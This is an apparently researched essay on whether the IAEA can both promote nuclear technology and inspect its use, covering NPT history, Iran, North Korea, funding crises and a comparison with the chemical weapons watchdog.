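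Their suspicion had a practical basis, because inspections would apply to countries that needed help but not to those that could build their own reactors. Davenport adds that negotiators struggled to explain how the inspections they were asking developing countries to accept would work. Many of these countries concluded that the great powers wanted to limit their access to the technology.

Rich countries disliked inspection too, mainly because they feared industrial espionage. During the NPT negotiations, some European governments proposed to inspect themselves, which the United States opposed. Countries that sold uranium lobbied more successfully in the 1970s to have raw materials exempted from the new safeguards. German complaints about trade secrets were probably easier to settle with technical rules than Indian complaints about paternalism, which were tied to the memory of foreign rule.

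India took the IAEA's assistance but never joined the NPT. The agency's inspectors had just arrived in India in the spring of 1974 when the country exploded its first nuclear device. According to Roehrlich's account, retold in Sauter's (2023) review of *Inspectors for Peace*, they found out from smirking people at their hotel, who eventually showed them a newspaper. The inspectors had no right to enter the Canadian-supplied reactor that had made the plutonium. Assistance had helped bring India into the agency, but it had not persuaded India to accept inspectors everywhere or to give up the option of a bomb.

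### Demands for more assistance and more influence

In the 1970s the superpowers became less interested in development and more interested in nonproliferation. By then developing countries had many more votes in the General Conference. Toshihiro Higuchi, another contributor to Rentetzi and colleagues' roundtable, writes that these countries formed a powerful bloc that repeatedly resisted stronger safeguards and demanded more access to nuclear technology. Davenport says the G77's campaign for technical cooperation continues today.

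This pattern fits awkwardly with the theory that assistance wins consent, since resistance should then have weakened as the aid programme grew. But the aid fund was also shrinking relative to the safeguards budget in these years, so the G77 could reasonably say that the other side had not kept its part of the bargain. The pattern therefore doesn't show whether assistance fails to win consent or whether there was too little of it.

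In the 1980s the agency began to present inspection itself as a benefit, describing safeguards as a service that let countries demonstrate their good intentions. Blix compared this to a lift, whose passengers would trust regular checks by an outside company more than a sign saying that the owner had inspected it. The argument is more persuasive to a country whose neighbours might otherwise suspect it than to one that has no nuclear industry and that nobody suspects.

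Developing countries also wanted more say in how the agency worked, as the dispute over South Africa showed. South Africa, then under white minority rule, had held a Board seat as the most technically advanced member in its region. In 1963 South Africa and its Western allies headed off a call for its expulsion by insisting that the agency was purely scientific. Even the Ghanaian official presiding over the General Conference agreed that the agency's work lay outside politics. But that argument became less persuasive as more African and Asian countries joined, and South Africa lost its seat in 1977, according to Davenport and Higuchi, or 1976, according to Sauter.

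In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that the IAEA had inspected without finding any diversion. Iraq proposed expelling Israel from the agency, and in 1982 the General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The United States, the agency's largest donor, responded with a temporary boycott.

Extra grants could not have settled either dispute. In the South African case, developing countries objected to who sat on the Board, and in the Israeli case, many objected to an attack on a plant that was open to inspectors. The American boycott also showed that a dual mandate needs the consent of the countries that pay for it as well as those that receive the aid.

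### The suppliers' group and "nuclear apartheid"

After India's test, supplier states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975 and used it to agree on common export rules. Davenport presents the group as a product of cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both recognised that the IAEA could not control the spread of dual-use technology alone.

Many developing countries saw the group as a club of governments that already had the technology and decided who else could buy it. They had accepted a treaty that promised cooperation in peaceful uses, then found that a body most of them had not joined was making the rules. The suppliers could answer that the treaty protects only peaceful uses, and that no exporter has to sell a particular plant to a particular customer. Both sides can cite the treaty because its phrase "the fullest possible exchange" leaves open who decides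 what is possible.

The group also treated countries outside the treaty unevenly. In 1992 its members made comprehensive safeguards a general condition for exporting reactors and fuel to states without nuclear weapons, which gave countries a commercial reason to join the NPT. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had never joined and had tested more weapons in 1998. A country that had given up weapons to get access to nuclear trade could fairly question what it had gained.

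The suppliers may have made the IAEA's position easier. Higuchi notes that because they worked outside the agency, it could avoid the divisive issue of export controls. The IAEA could offer a country help with a cancer clinic while the suppliers refused to sell it an enrichment plant. Some of the goodwill that Roehrlich attributes to the dual mandate may therefore exist because the suppliers, rather than the IAEA, refused such sales.

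Critics of this system, including Indian officials defending their refusal to join the NPT, have called it "nuclear apartheid". They objected mainly to the treaty's division of the world into five countries that may have nuclear weapons and all the others, which may not. The comparison with apartheid is exaggerated, since governments chose to sign the treaty and black South Africans had no such choice. But the treaty's text does treat countries unequally, based only on the date of a country's first test, and better access to reactors would not change that.

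### Why some countries refuse the Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol is a useful test of consent because countries can refuse it without leaving the NPT or losing IAEA assistance. Most countries with safeguards agreements had accepted it by 2012, but Davenport reports that several refused even to negotiate, saying the great powers were trying to make access to nuclear technology too burdensome. She says their objection resembles arguments from the 1950s.

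Some governments have given more specific reasons for resisting the protocol. Brazil said in its 2008 National Defence Strategy that it would not accept additions to the NPT that widened the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament. Egyptian governments have objected to further obligations while Israel remains outside the treaty. Both countries regard the protocol as a new concession and want something in return that the IAEA's aid department can't provide.

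Brazil's position on disarmament may also have been convenient. The country enriches uranium and has tried to protect the design of its machines from inspectors, so it would have had a reason to refuse even if the nuclear powers had been disarming. Its government may have been sincere about disarmament and also wanted to guard its technology. Seeing how Brazil responded to a real reduction in nuclear arsenals, or to a credible promise to protect its secrets, would show which mattered more.

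The IAEA's aid figures give little sign that states received more help for accepting the Additional Protocol. In 2007, the 62 recipients without a protocol in force received an average of about $0.7 million each, and the others about $0.8 million. The averages don't show what would happen if the agency gave more to countries that accepted, but many members would probably see that as a new condition on aid they already have a right to.

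Aid may help in countries that do not object to the protocol in principle. The protocol requires fuller reports, and a small government may have nobody trained to write them. Training an official is cheap and removes that obstacle. It would not persuade a government that has plenty of experts and has decided to refuse.

### What the review conferences show

NPT members meet every five years or so to review how well the treaty is working, and they adopt a final document only if everyone agrees. They last agreed on one in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without one.

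The 2026 conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, revised a draft repeatedly, shortening it from 13 pages to eight. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report that the main obstacle was a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told them that the United States insisted on keeping a criticism of Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet decided not to put the document forward.

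The earlier conferences had also failed over regional disputes. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even though they can't ignore them. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks that blaming the latest failure on the dispute over Iran hides the draft's shortcomings.

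There is a lot to support Wan's view in the list of what negotiators removed. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), they removed or weakened passages on:

- the urgency of nuclear disarmament
- the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely
- criticism of countries that were modernising and expanding their arsenals
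- a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026

Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments that other countries had asked them to make. They did so while accusing one another of arms build-ups and, in China's case, of a secret nuclear test.

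Sethi and Samudra (2026) recount that another passage, on sharing nuclear weapons with allies, had lost its substance by the third revision and disappeared from the fourth. Less than two months before the conference, France had announced plans to extend its nuclear cooperation to eight European partners. For a country with no nuclear-armed ally, such arrangements add to the inequality, because some states that have renounced the bomb are still protected by it.

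After the conference, Ireland, speaking for a group that includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, complained that the nuclear powers had shown too little flexibility. Countries friendlier to the United States have similar complaints. In a working paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), a group that includes Japan judged progress on past commitments inadequate, particularly on disarmament.

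Peaceful assistance was not the obstacle in any of the three failures. Nor was it in 1990, when delegates discussed peaceful uses at length but could not agree on disarmament or a nuclear test ban, according to MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*. Countries may be fairly satisfied with the assistance, or they may consider other disputes more urgent. They are far from fully satisfied, since *The fault lines that persist* (Khotcholava, 2026) includes peaceful uses among the areas where members remain divided.

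A failed conference is also a poor measure of general opinion. Any one of 191 members can prevent agreement, so the result may reflect the positions of Washington, Moscow or Tehran more than those of the countries that receive aid. Attendance may be a better measure. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* reports that only four countries sent a minister to give their opening statement in 2026, far fewer than usual. Yet Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, found that countries still strongly supported the treaty in their statements. Many governments seem to value the treaty without expecting much from its meetings.

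### Other reasons for giving up the bomb

Countries may accept nuclear controls for reasons other than assistance. A government may join the NPT because it wants its neighbours to remain without nuclear weapons too, and inspections give each country some assurance about the others. Such a government benefits from the inspections themselves and might accept them without any aid.

Pressure from a powerful ally is another explanation. The United States pressed South Korea into ending its weapons programme in the 1970s. Taiwan also promised restraint that decade, but continued in secret until renewed American pressure ended its programme in 1988. A few IAEA grants are unlikely to have mattered much by comparison.

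The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explain compliance as the result of both pressure and a bargain. They argue that the superpowers shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons because its early stages had disrupted their own alliances. In their account, the superpowers therefore colluded to force some countries to comply. Coercion takes a lot of resources, so this was practical only if most countries complied voluntarily.

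Suppose 100 countries might seek a bomb. Coercing one takes ten units of money and political effort, and the superpowers are together willing to commit 100 units, enough to coerce ten countries. If 90 countries comply voluntarily, the superpowers can coerce the rest. If only 50 do, 40 will remain free to seek a bomb. A benefit that persuades one more country to comply is worth up to ten units to the superpowers, even if it would never persuade the most determined countries.

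Coe and Vaynman found evidence of collusion in how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the NPT. Their theory's predictions also matched data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply. Davenport's account of the Cold War is consistent with their findings. She notes that the United States put an agreement with the Soviet Union ahead of its plans to share nuclear weapons more widely with European allies, so it probably wanted the treaty for its own reasons.

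If the theory is right that pressure and assistance make each other more effective, evidence that pressure worked doesn't show that assistance was useless. But the theory doesn't show that assistance was the part of the bargain that persuaded most countries. The bargain also included access to nuclear trade, a promise of disarmament and restraint by everyone else.

India, Israel and Pakistan help distinguish between these explanations. All three could receive IAEA assistance without joining the NPT, so the assistance gave them no reason to join. Each had hostile neighbours and built a bomb. North Korea was also receiving aid when it left the agency in 1994. In these countries security mattered much more than aid. A small country with no nuclear industry, by contrast, gives up almost nothing by joining, so even a modest aid programme might persuade it to join, though it might have joined anyway.

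The answer therefore depends on which decision a government is making.

| Decision | Evidence that assistance helps | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the IAEA | Six governments' representatives told GAO that it was their main reason for taking part | They had an interest in protecting the aid |
| Joining the NPT | Access to peaceful technology was part of the bargain | Countries could get IAEA aid without joining |
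| Not seeking weapons | Dependence on foreign fuel restrained some countries | Brown and Kaplow linked fuel-cycle aid to more weapons programmes |
| Accepting the Additional Protocol | Training may help small governments with the paperwork | Countries that refused received almost as much aid |
| Voicing approval | Governments still praise the treaty's promise of peaceful uses | The same governments criticise unequal rights and slow disarmament |

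Brown and Kaplow's study comes closest to measuring the effect of IAEA assistance on restraint, and it found that aid for fuel-cycle projects was associated with less restraint. It did not examine whether recipients were more likely to join the treaty, accept the protocol or regard the rules as fair. To study that, researchers would need to compare similar countries whose aid changed for reasons unrelated to their nuclear policies, such as a sudden shortage of donor money, and check whether those countries became less willing to accept inspection or support the agency in votes.

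### What assistance can and cannot buy

IAEA assistance has brought states real benefits. In a speech published as *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, Ford (2018), then a US assistant secretary of state, listed dozens of them. The agency had helped Panama increase its rice yield by 50 per cent, Senegal eradicate tsetse flies and Honduras set up a service to treat about 1,000 cancer patients a year. The United States had paid nearly a third of the programme's extra contributions from 2011 to 2017, more than the next 11 donors combined. A health minister who gets a cancer clinic this way has good reason to want her country to stay in the agency, whatever she thinks of the NPT.

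Ford said that all these countries owed the help to the nonproliferation system, since nobody could safely share nuclear technology without it. Many recipients think assistance is part of what they are owed for accepting inspection and giving up weapons, so each side can think the other is ungrateful. Ford's examples also come mostly from farming, medicine and water management, and generous help in those fields may do little to calm the most bitter disputes over access, which concern enrichment and reprocessing.

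An aid programme is even less able to provide disarmament. In BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), Alexis Cudey argues that the treaty's legitimacy depends on each group of countries seeing the other keep its promises. He notes that every nuclear-armed country is modernising its weapons, while others still face nonproliferation demands. After the 2026 conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that it was wrong to assume other countries would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

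The IAEA has never had the authority to make the nuclear powers disarm. According to Sauter's review, the United States wanted the new agency kept separate from the UN disarmament talks, which is one reason it became an independent organisation. That separation may have made it easier for the superpowers to cooperate within the agency, but it also left the agency with little to offer countries that mainly objected to the superpowers' weapons.

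Some governments have looked for a remedy in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, which applies the same ban to all its members. The treaty will need a body to verify disarmament. Sauter reports that many countries opposed giving the IAEA this job, despite its trained inspectors and decades of experience.

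## Can a body with both jobs last?

The IAEA has both promoted nuclear technology and inspected its use for nearly seventy years. But "lasting" can mean that the organisation survives, that its members stay, or that its inspections still restrain them, and one can happen without the others. In late November 2026 the agency was still operating and Iran was still a member, yet inspectors had not seen Iran's most dangerous uranium for 17 months.

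An organisation survives as long as enough governments pay its staff. Countries may stay in a body that no longer affects what they do, since membership usually costs little and brings a vote. It is harder for the body to restrain its members, because that depends on what a government would gain and lose by breaking away.

### A model of the decision to stay

A simple model can separate those gains and losses, though it is only an illustration and nobody has measured its quantities for a real country. Suppose a state receives assistance worth a and accepts inspection, which is a burden of c. It could break the rules and gain a dangerous capability worth v. Others would catch the breach with probability p and impose a punishment of s, so the state expects to lose ps. The giver can take back a share r of the assistance (its revocability). The assistance also adds ka to the value of the dangerous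 capability, where k is the spillover.

A state that stays ends up with a − c. One that breaks away keeps the assistance that nobody can take back, a(1 − r), gains v + ak and expects to lose ps. It will stay if

a − c ≥ a(1 − r) + v + ak − ps,

which simplifies to

a(r − k) ≥ v + c − ps.

The left side is the pull of the assistance. The right side is the temptation that remains after the threat of punishment. The table uses a = 12, v = 10, c = 2, s = 14 and k = 0.3.

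| Case | r | p | Pull of the assistance | Remaining temptation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most aid is revocable | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 | Stays |
| Most aid is irrevocable | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 5 | Leaves |
| Most aid is irrevocable, but detection is better | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Stays |

The first state might receive mostly fuel and the second mostly training. To keep the second state by aid alone, donors would have to raise aid, a, from 12 to 50. Better inspection would also work if it raised the chance of detection to about 0.77. Above about 0.86, the threat of punishment would be enough to keep the state without any aid.

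More assistance makes the breach more attractive when k exceeds r. If the giver can revoke only a fifth of the aid (r is 0.2) and k is still 0.3, the pull is −1.2, and doubling the aid makes it −2.4. Nobody knows how often this happens, because researchers disagree about the size of the spillover.

The model assumes that a state is certain to lose its revocable aid, which fits a state that leaves openly. A state that cheats in secret must still accept inspectors, but it loses the aid only if they catch it. A state that could cheat in secret will therefore comply only if a(pr − k) ≥ v − ps. With the numbers in the table's first row, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 3, so a state that would not leave openly would still cheat. Generous aid may therefore keep a state in the system without stopping it from cheating.

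The model also leaves out a lot of politics. It treats the state as a single actor with fixed aims, though its generals, scientists and diplomats may want different things. It omits legitimacy, which might persuade a state to stay even when it would gain more by leaving. It also assumes that donors will keep paying, that other countries will punish a breach, and that a state that complies is safe.

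### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974 and the NPT in 1985, but its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect only in 1992. In March 1993, shortly after refusing the special inspection, it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its plutonium-producing reactor without letting inspectors preserve the evidence of how much plutonium it had made. On 10 June the Board suspended all aid to North Korea except medical projects, and three days later North Korea left the IAEA.

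Despite the timing, the loss of aid probably did not drive North Korea out, because the sums were too small. The two uranium projects had cost less than $60,000 a year on average. The government was quarrelling over inspections that could have revealed a hidden stock of plutonium, and it was facing the threat of UN sanctions. In the model's terms, a was tiny compared with v, so it hardly mattered how much of the aid the Board could revoke.

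A much larger offer did have some effect. In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two light-water reactors and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze, although North Korea was no longer a member of the agency. Supplies of fuel oil, like those of reactor fuel, are easy to cut off, and the freeze held for eight years.

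The deal broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment. The suppliers stopped the oil, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the NPT. It tested its first bomb in 2006 and showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant in 2010. The oil had apparently discouraged the activity that inspectors were watching more than it discouraged enrichment, which they weren't watching, as we would expect from the model's version for secret cheating. The suppliers could also carry out their threat to stop the oil only once, and after they did, North Korea had less to lose by expelling the inspectors.

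This history is better evidence for pairing benefits with inspection than for putting both in one organisation. The IAEA supplied the inspectors, while an international consortium supplied the oil and was to build the reactors. The agency's promotional work doesn't seem to have affected the freeze or its collapse.

The agency survived North Korea's departure, but it has not regained its ability to restrain the country's weapons programme. In September 2026, Grossi said that North Korea was continuing the programme and called this a reminder of what happens when countries cross red lines, according to *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026).

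### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in nearly twenty years. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, and the main complaint was that Iran had not explained nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The timing doesn't show that the finding caused the attack, which must have taken far longer than a day to prepare. But other governments saw a country bombed while inspectors were still working there.

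In an IAEA (2025) statement of 23 June, Grossi warned that the conflict "risks collapsing the global nuclear non-proliferation regime". In early July, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, though the suspension wasn't complete at first. By November, inspectors were back at many of the facilities that the attacks had missed, Grossi told the Board in a later IAEA (2025) statement. But they could not enter the bombed sites, and they carried out fewer than half as many inspections in Iran in 2025 as in 2024, according to LB.ua's *МАГАТЕ висловило догану Ірану через зникнення частини запасів урану* (2026).

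A new war began on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped all its field work in Iran. Inspectors returned in June, but only to the Russian-supplied power plant at Bushehr. Grossi told the Board in an IAEA (2026) statement that by then the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites. It no longer had the unbroken record of counts, seals and camera data that lets inspectors vouch for material. If inspectors regain access to those sites, they will have to establish what is there almost from the beginning.

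The missing material includes about 8,600 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which the agency says could make up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. In November 2026 the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News. This doesn't mean that inspectors have found a diversion. Grossi had told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

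Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. On 15 November its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war was over for good. He suspected that the request for inspections was meant to reveal how well the American weapons had worked. These objections could come from a government that is hiding uranium or from one that fears inspections would show its attackers how much damage they did.

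Iran's complaint exposes a weakness in the model, in which only states that break away are punished. Suppose a state that complies has a chance q of suffering the same punishment. Then only the difference between p and q deters it from breaking away, and the condition becomes a(r − k) ≥ v + c − (p − q)s. With q at 0.3, the remaining temptation in the table's first row rises from 5 to 9.2, well above the pull of 6. Iran is an imperfect example, because the Board had found it in breach before the attack. Still, other governments may conclude that admitting inspectors gives them little protection.

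The attacks also made detection harder. Inspectors had been checking the 60 per cent uranium regularly until June 2025 and have not seen it since. The model treats detection (p) and punishment (s) as separate quantities, but in Iran a very severe punishment took away much of the inspectors' ability to catch the next breach. Bombing may still have delayed an Iranian weapon by destroying equipment, but nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence where the uranium is.

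The Board has kept voting against Iran. A resolution in November 2025 demanded that Iran account for its uranium "without delay" and passed by 19 votes to 3, with 12 abstentions, according to Radio Farda's *تصویب قطعنامهٔ آژانس؛ «ایران درباره ذخایر اورانیوم و تأسیسات هستهایش گزارش دهد»*. In June 2026, 60 per cent of the Board supported another resolution. The referral to the Security Council that September won 23 votes, with Russia, China and Niger against, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. The majorities have grown partly because the Board's membership changed, and the votes have not got inspectors into the bombed sites.

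The referral may add little pressure, since Russia and China can veto new action in the Security Council. In June they also joined Iran in calling the Board's agenda item on Iran legally invalid, as Russia's ambassador in Vienna recalled in *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation* (Ulyanov, 2026). The United States and several European countries think the old UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, but Russia and China deny it. With the great powers divided, punishment by vote is much less certain than p and s imply.

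### Whether promotion mattered in Iran

IAEA aid to Iran was never large, and the restrictions of 2007 had already reduced it, so the Board had almost nothing to withhold in 2025. Iranian politicians who want to leave the NPT hardly mention aid. Ebrahim Rezaei, spokesman for the parliament's national security committee, said the treaty "has brought us no benefit" because it had not protected Iran from attack by nuclear powers, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. No technical cooperation programme can provide that protection.

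But the sponsors of the bill he was defending still seem to want help with the technology. The bill would take the country out of the treaty, but it would also endorse partnerships on peaceful nuclear work with members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian group that includes China and Russia, and with the BRICS group of emerging economies. If other suppliers will provide that help, the IAEA's aid gives it less leverage, because a state can replace what the agency takes away.

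Bushehr is the best evidence that promotion mattered. It runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, and it was the only Iranian site that inspectors visited between the February war and mid-November 2026, once in June and again from 12 to 15 September. A government that depends on imported fuel has a reason to keep its supplier satisfied, and the supplier may want inspectors there. But Iran also has less to hide at Bushehr, and the plant was not among the sites wrecked in 2025. In any case, the benefit that could be withdrawn comes from Russia. The IAEA's own projects at Bushehr were small and mostly concerned safety.

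Iran could still leave the NPT. Lawmakers submitted a new bill after the September referral, and on 23 November 2026 the chairman of the national security committee said parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law urgently, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026). The threat may be a bargaining move. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran remained committed to not building weapons but might withdraw in response to threats.

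Iran could leave the treaty and stay in the agency, which already has members outside the treaty, such as India, Israel and Pakistan. The agency would then keep all 180 members but lose its right to inspect all of Iran's nuclear material.

### Late payments and reluctant donors

A shortage of cash threatens inspection in every country. Even a body with sound accounts can run out of money to pay its staff. In November 2025 the EU (2025) was already worried about a "serious liquidity situation", meaning that the agency was short of cash because members were paying late. By May 2026 unpaid contributions had reached nearly a third of the 2025 assessment. The EU called the increase unprecedented, although it was reassured that the agency's overall finances were stable.

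In June Grossi told the Board that the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August. More than half of its members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid their contributions for the year, according to the EU (2026). The agency got past August, and its General Conference opened on 14 September, as Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026) reports. But an inspectorate with only two months of assured funding will struggle to hire specialists or plan long investigations.

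Much of the problem comes from the United States and China. They owe 45 per cent of the agency's budget between them, and both have increasingly paid late, according to The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). John Tilemann, a former Australian diplomat and chief of staff to two Directors General, wrote the article with the safeguards expert John Carlson. They note that the only penalty for not paying is the loss of voting rights once a member is more than two years behind. They think this penalty has deterred long defaults, but it lets a country withhold more than a year's dues and keep its vote.

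The agency keeps a reserve for such gaps, and its staff have proposed raising it to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about one month of spending. The EU supports the increase. The American and Chinese contributions together pay for more than five months, so the larger reserve would help with a late payment from a medium-sized country but not with a long delay by either of the two largest contributors.

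Members can also exert influence by delaying payments. Before the General Conference in September 2025, Iran proposed a resolution condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. Diplomats said the United States had threatened to cut its payments if the resolution passed, according to dpa-AFX's *IAEA-Konferenz verurteilt Angriffe auf Iran nicht*. Iran withdrew the resolution at the last moment. EU countries had also indicated they would vote against it, so it might have failed without the threat. Even so, such a threat makes it harder to persuade other members that the agency treats countries equally.

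American payments to other organisations have been unreliable too. The United States owes the UN about $5 billion, paid it nothing in 2025 and has left the World Health Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency (Amiri and Lee, 2026, *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*). *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes reported limits on American funding for two nonproliferation bodies that the State Department had said directly advance American security.

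The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose main job is verification, was missing a quarter of its $91 million budget in November 2026. The United States had paid only 20 per cent of its contribution by October, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The IAEA's cash crisis is therefore hard to blame on its dual mandate. Dropping the promotional work would not make the largest members pay on time, and it would remove one of other members' reasons for paying at all.

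The shortage still affects the two jobs differently. Verification receives 39 per cent of the assessed operational budget, so it would lose more than €48 million if the €124.2 million in unpaid contributions reduced every programme's share by the same percentage. The aid programme would lose much less because it relies mostly on voluntary contributions.

Cuts to inspection can undo what assistance achieves. In the table's first row, the state stays because the pull of the aid (6) exceeds the remaining temptation (5). If a shortage of inspectors lowered the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.4, the temptation would rise to 6.4, and the state would leave even though its aid had not changed. Developing countries that resist spending on safeguards, and rich countries that pay late, may both be weakening the bargain they rely on.

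Members have argued for decades about which job deserves more money, and budget limits have made the argument worse. Tilemann and Carlson describe how the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of large Western contributors, began in the 1980s to hold UN budgets level after inflation. It later insisted on holding them level with no adjustment for inflation, which cuts them in real terms every year. Some of these governments then paid extra for the programmes they considered vital. The extra money keeps important work going, but it lets donors choose the agency's priorities outside the budget that all members approve. A country that wants more cancer clinics may then get the impression that rich members have plenty of money for inspection and none for development.

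Members now seem to find it hard to agree even on routine matters. In September 2026 the General Conference adopted none of its five traditional resolutions, which normally deal with both assistance and safeguards, according to Russia's mission in Vienna (RIA Novosti, *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций*, 2026). Russia is a party to several of the disputes among members. Inspectors and aid staff can work without such resolutions, but if members keep failing to agree on them, budgets and appointments may become harder to settle too.

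### Why the agency has survived

The IAEA has nonetheless survived the Cold War, Iraq's secret nuclear programme, North Korea's exit, and repeated boycotts and budget disputes. Only four countries have withdrawn, and all except North Korea (Cambodia, Honduras and Nicaragua) later rejoined.

The dual mandate probably helped the IAEA last, because it gives different countries different reasons to stay. The United States, its largest donor, has left other UN bodies but remains in this one, presumably because it values the inspections. Many poorer members have little nuclear material to inspect and care mostly about the agency's help with medicine and farming. With only one of these jobs, the agency might have lost some support from one group or the other. This is hard to test because there is no single-mandate IAEA to compare it with. The agency also became difficult to replace once most of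 the world had signed safeguards agreements with it under the NPT.

The agency's help can matter most in an emergency. In May 2026 a drone damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, which had to switch to backup diesel generators. Radiation levels stayed normal and nobody was hurt. Grossi said that the staff on duty had responded effectively and that the IAEA had trained them for such an event. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a government with a reactor in a war zone has good reason to want such training.

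Demand for both jobs is likely to grow. The IAEA estimated in September 2026 that the world's nuclear power capacity could more than triple by 2060, partly to supply electricity for artificial intelligence. More reactors would mean more requests for training and more material to inspect, all paid for from a budget that shrinks every year after inflation.

An inspectorate that survives can also wait for a government to change, a benefit the model leaves out. In 2008, the agency was investigating Syria over an undeclared reactor, and the Board approved Syria's request for a power-plant study. For years the agency got few answers. President Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, and in September 2026 Grossi reported "historic progress" in resolving the remaining questions about Syria's nuclear activities.

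## How have other international bodies joined or separated the two jobs?

The IAEA's history alone can't show which of its troubles come from the dual mandate and which from nuclear technology. Governments have made similar bargains over chemicals, germs, seabed minerals and the gases that damage the ozone layer, dividing the work differently each time.

### Chemical weapons: many inspectors, little aid

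The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Wasil and colleagues note that its designers modelled it on the IAEA. By July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. They also visit ordinary chemical plants to check that nobody is making weapons there.

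The promotional job comes from Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members must carry out the convention without hampering one another's economic or technological development, and they have a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and information for peaceful purposes. The same phrase appears in Article IV of the NPT.

The OPCW spends far more on inspection than on promoting peaceful chemistry. Its 2024 budget was €79.7 million, including €32.8 million (41 per cent) for verification and the inspectorate and €7.8 million (10 per cent) for international cooperation and assistance (OPCW, 2025). Even that 10 per cent overstates the budget for peaceful chemistry, because the cooperation programme also helps members protect themselves against chemical attack (OPCW, *Status of Implementation of Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2026). However, donors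 pay for some of the training separately. The IAEA, by contrast, has more money for promotion than for verification.

The OPCW has not always managed to spend all its cooperation money. In 2023 it budgeted €7.7 million and spent €6.5 million. In its budget decision for 2026 and 2027, the OPCW (2025) acknowledges that in some past years it moved unspent cooperation funds to other programmes. A developing country might reasonably take this as a sign of the organisation's priorities. But the inspectorate also underspent its budget, by €3.3 million in 2024.

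Most of the help is training. From August 2024 to August 2025 the OPCW ran 35 courses and workshops for 882 people from 122 countries, according to its *Progress Made and Review of the Status of Implementation of Article XI* (2025). It also supported 23 research projects, ten fellowships and 12 conferences. Its best-known course takes chemists and engineers, mostly from developing countries, to The Hague, then to a model plant at a British university and then to a working chemical factory. Iran, Pakistan and Cuba each had a participant in 2024.

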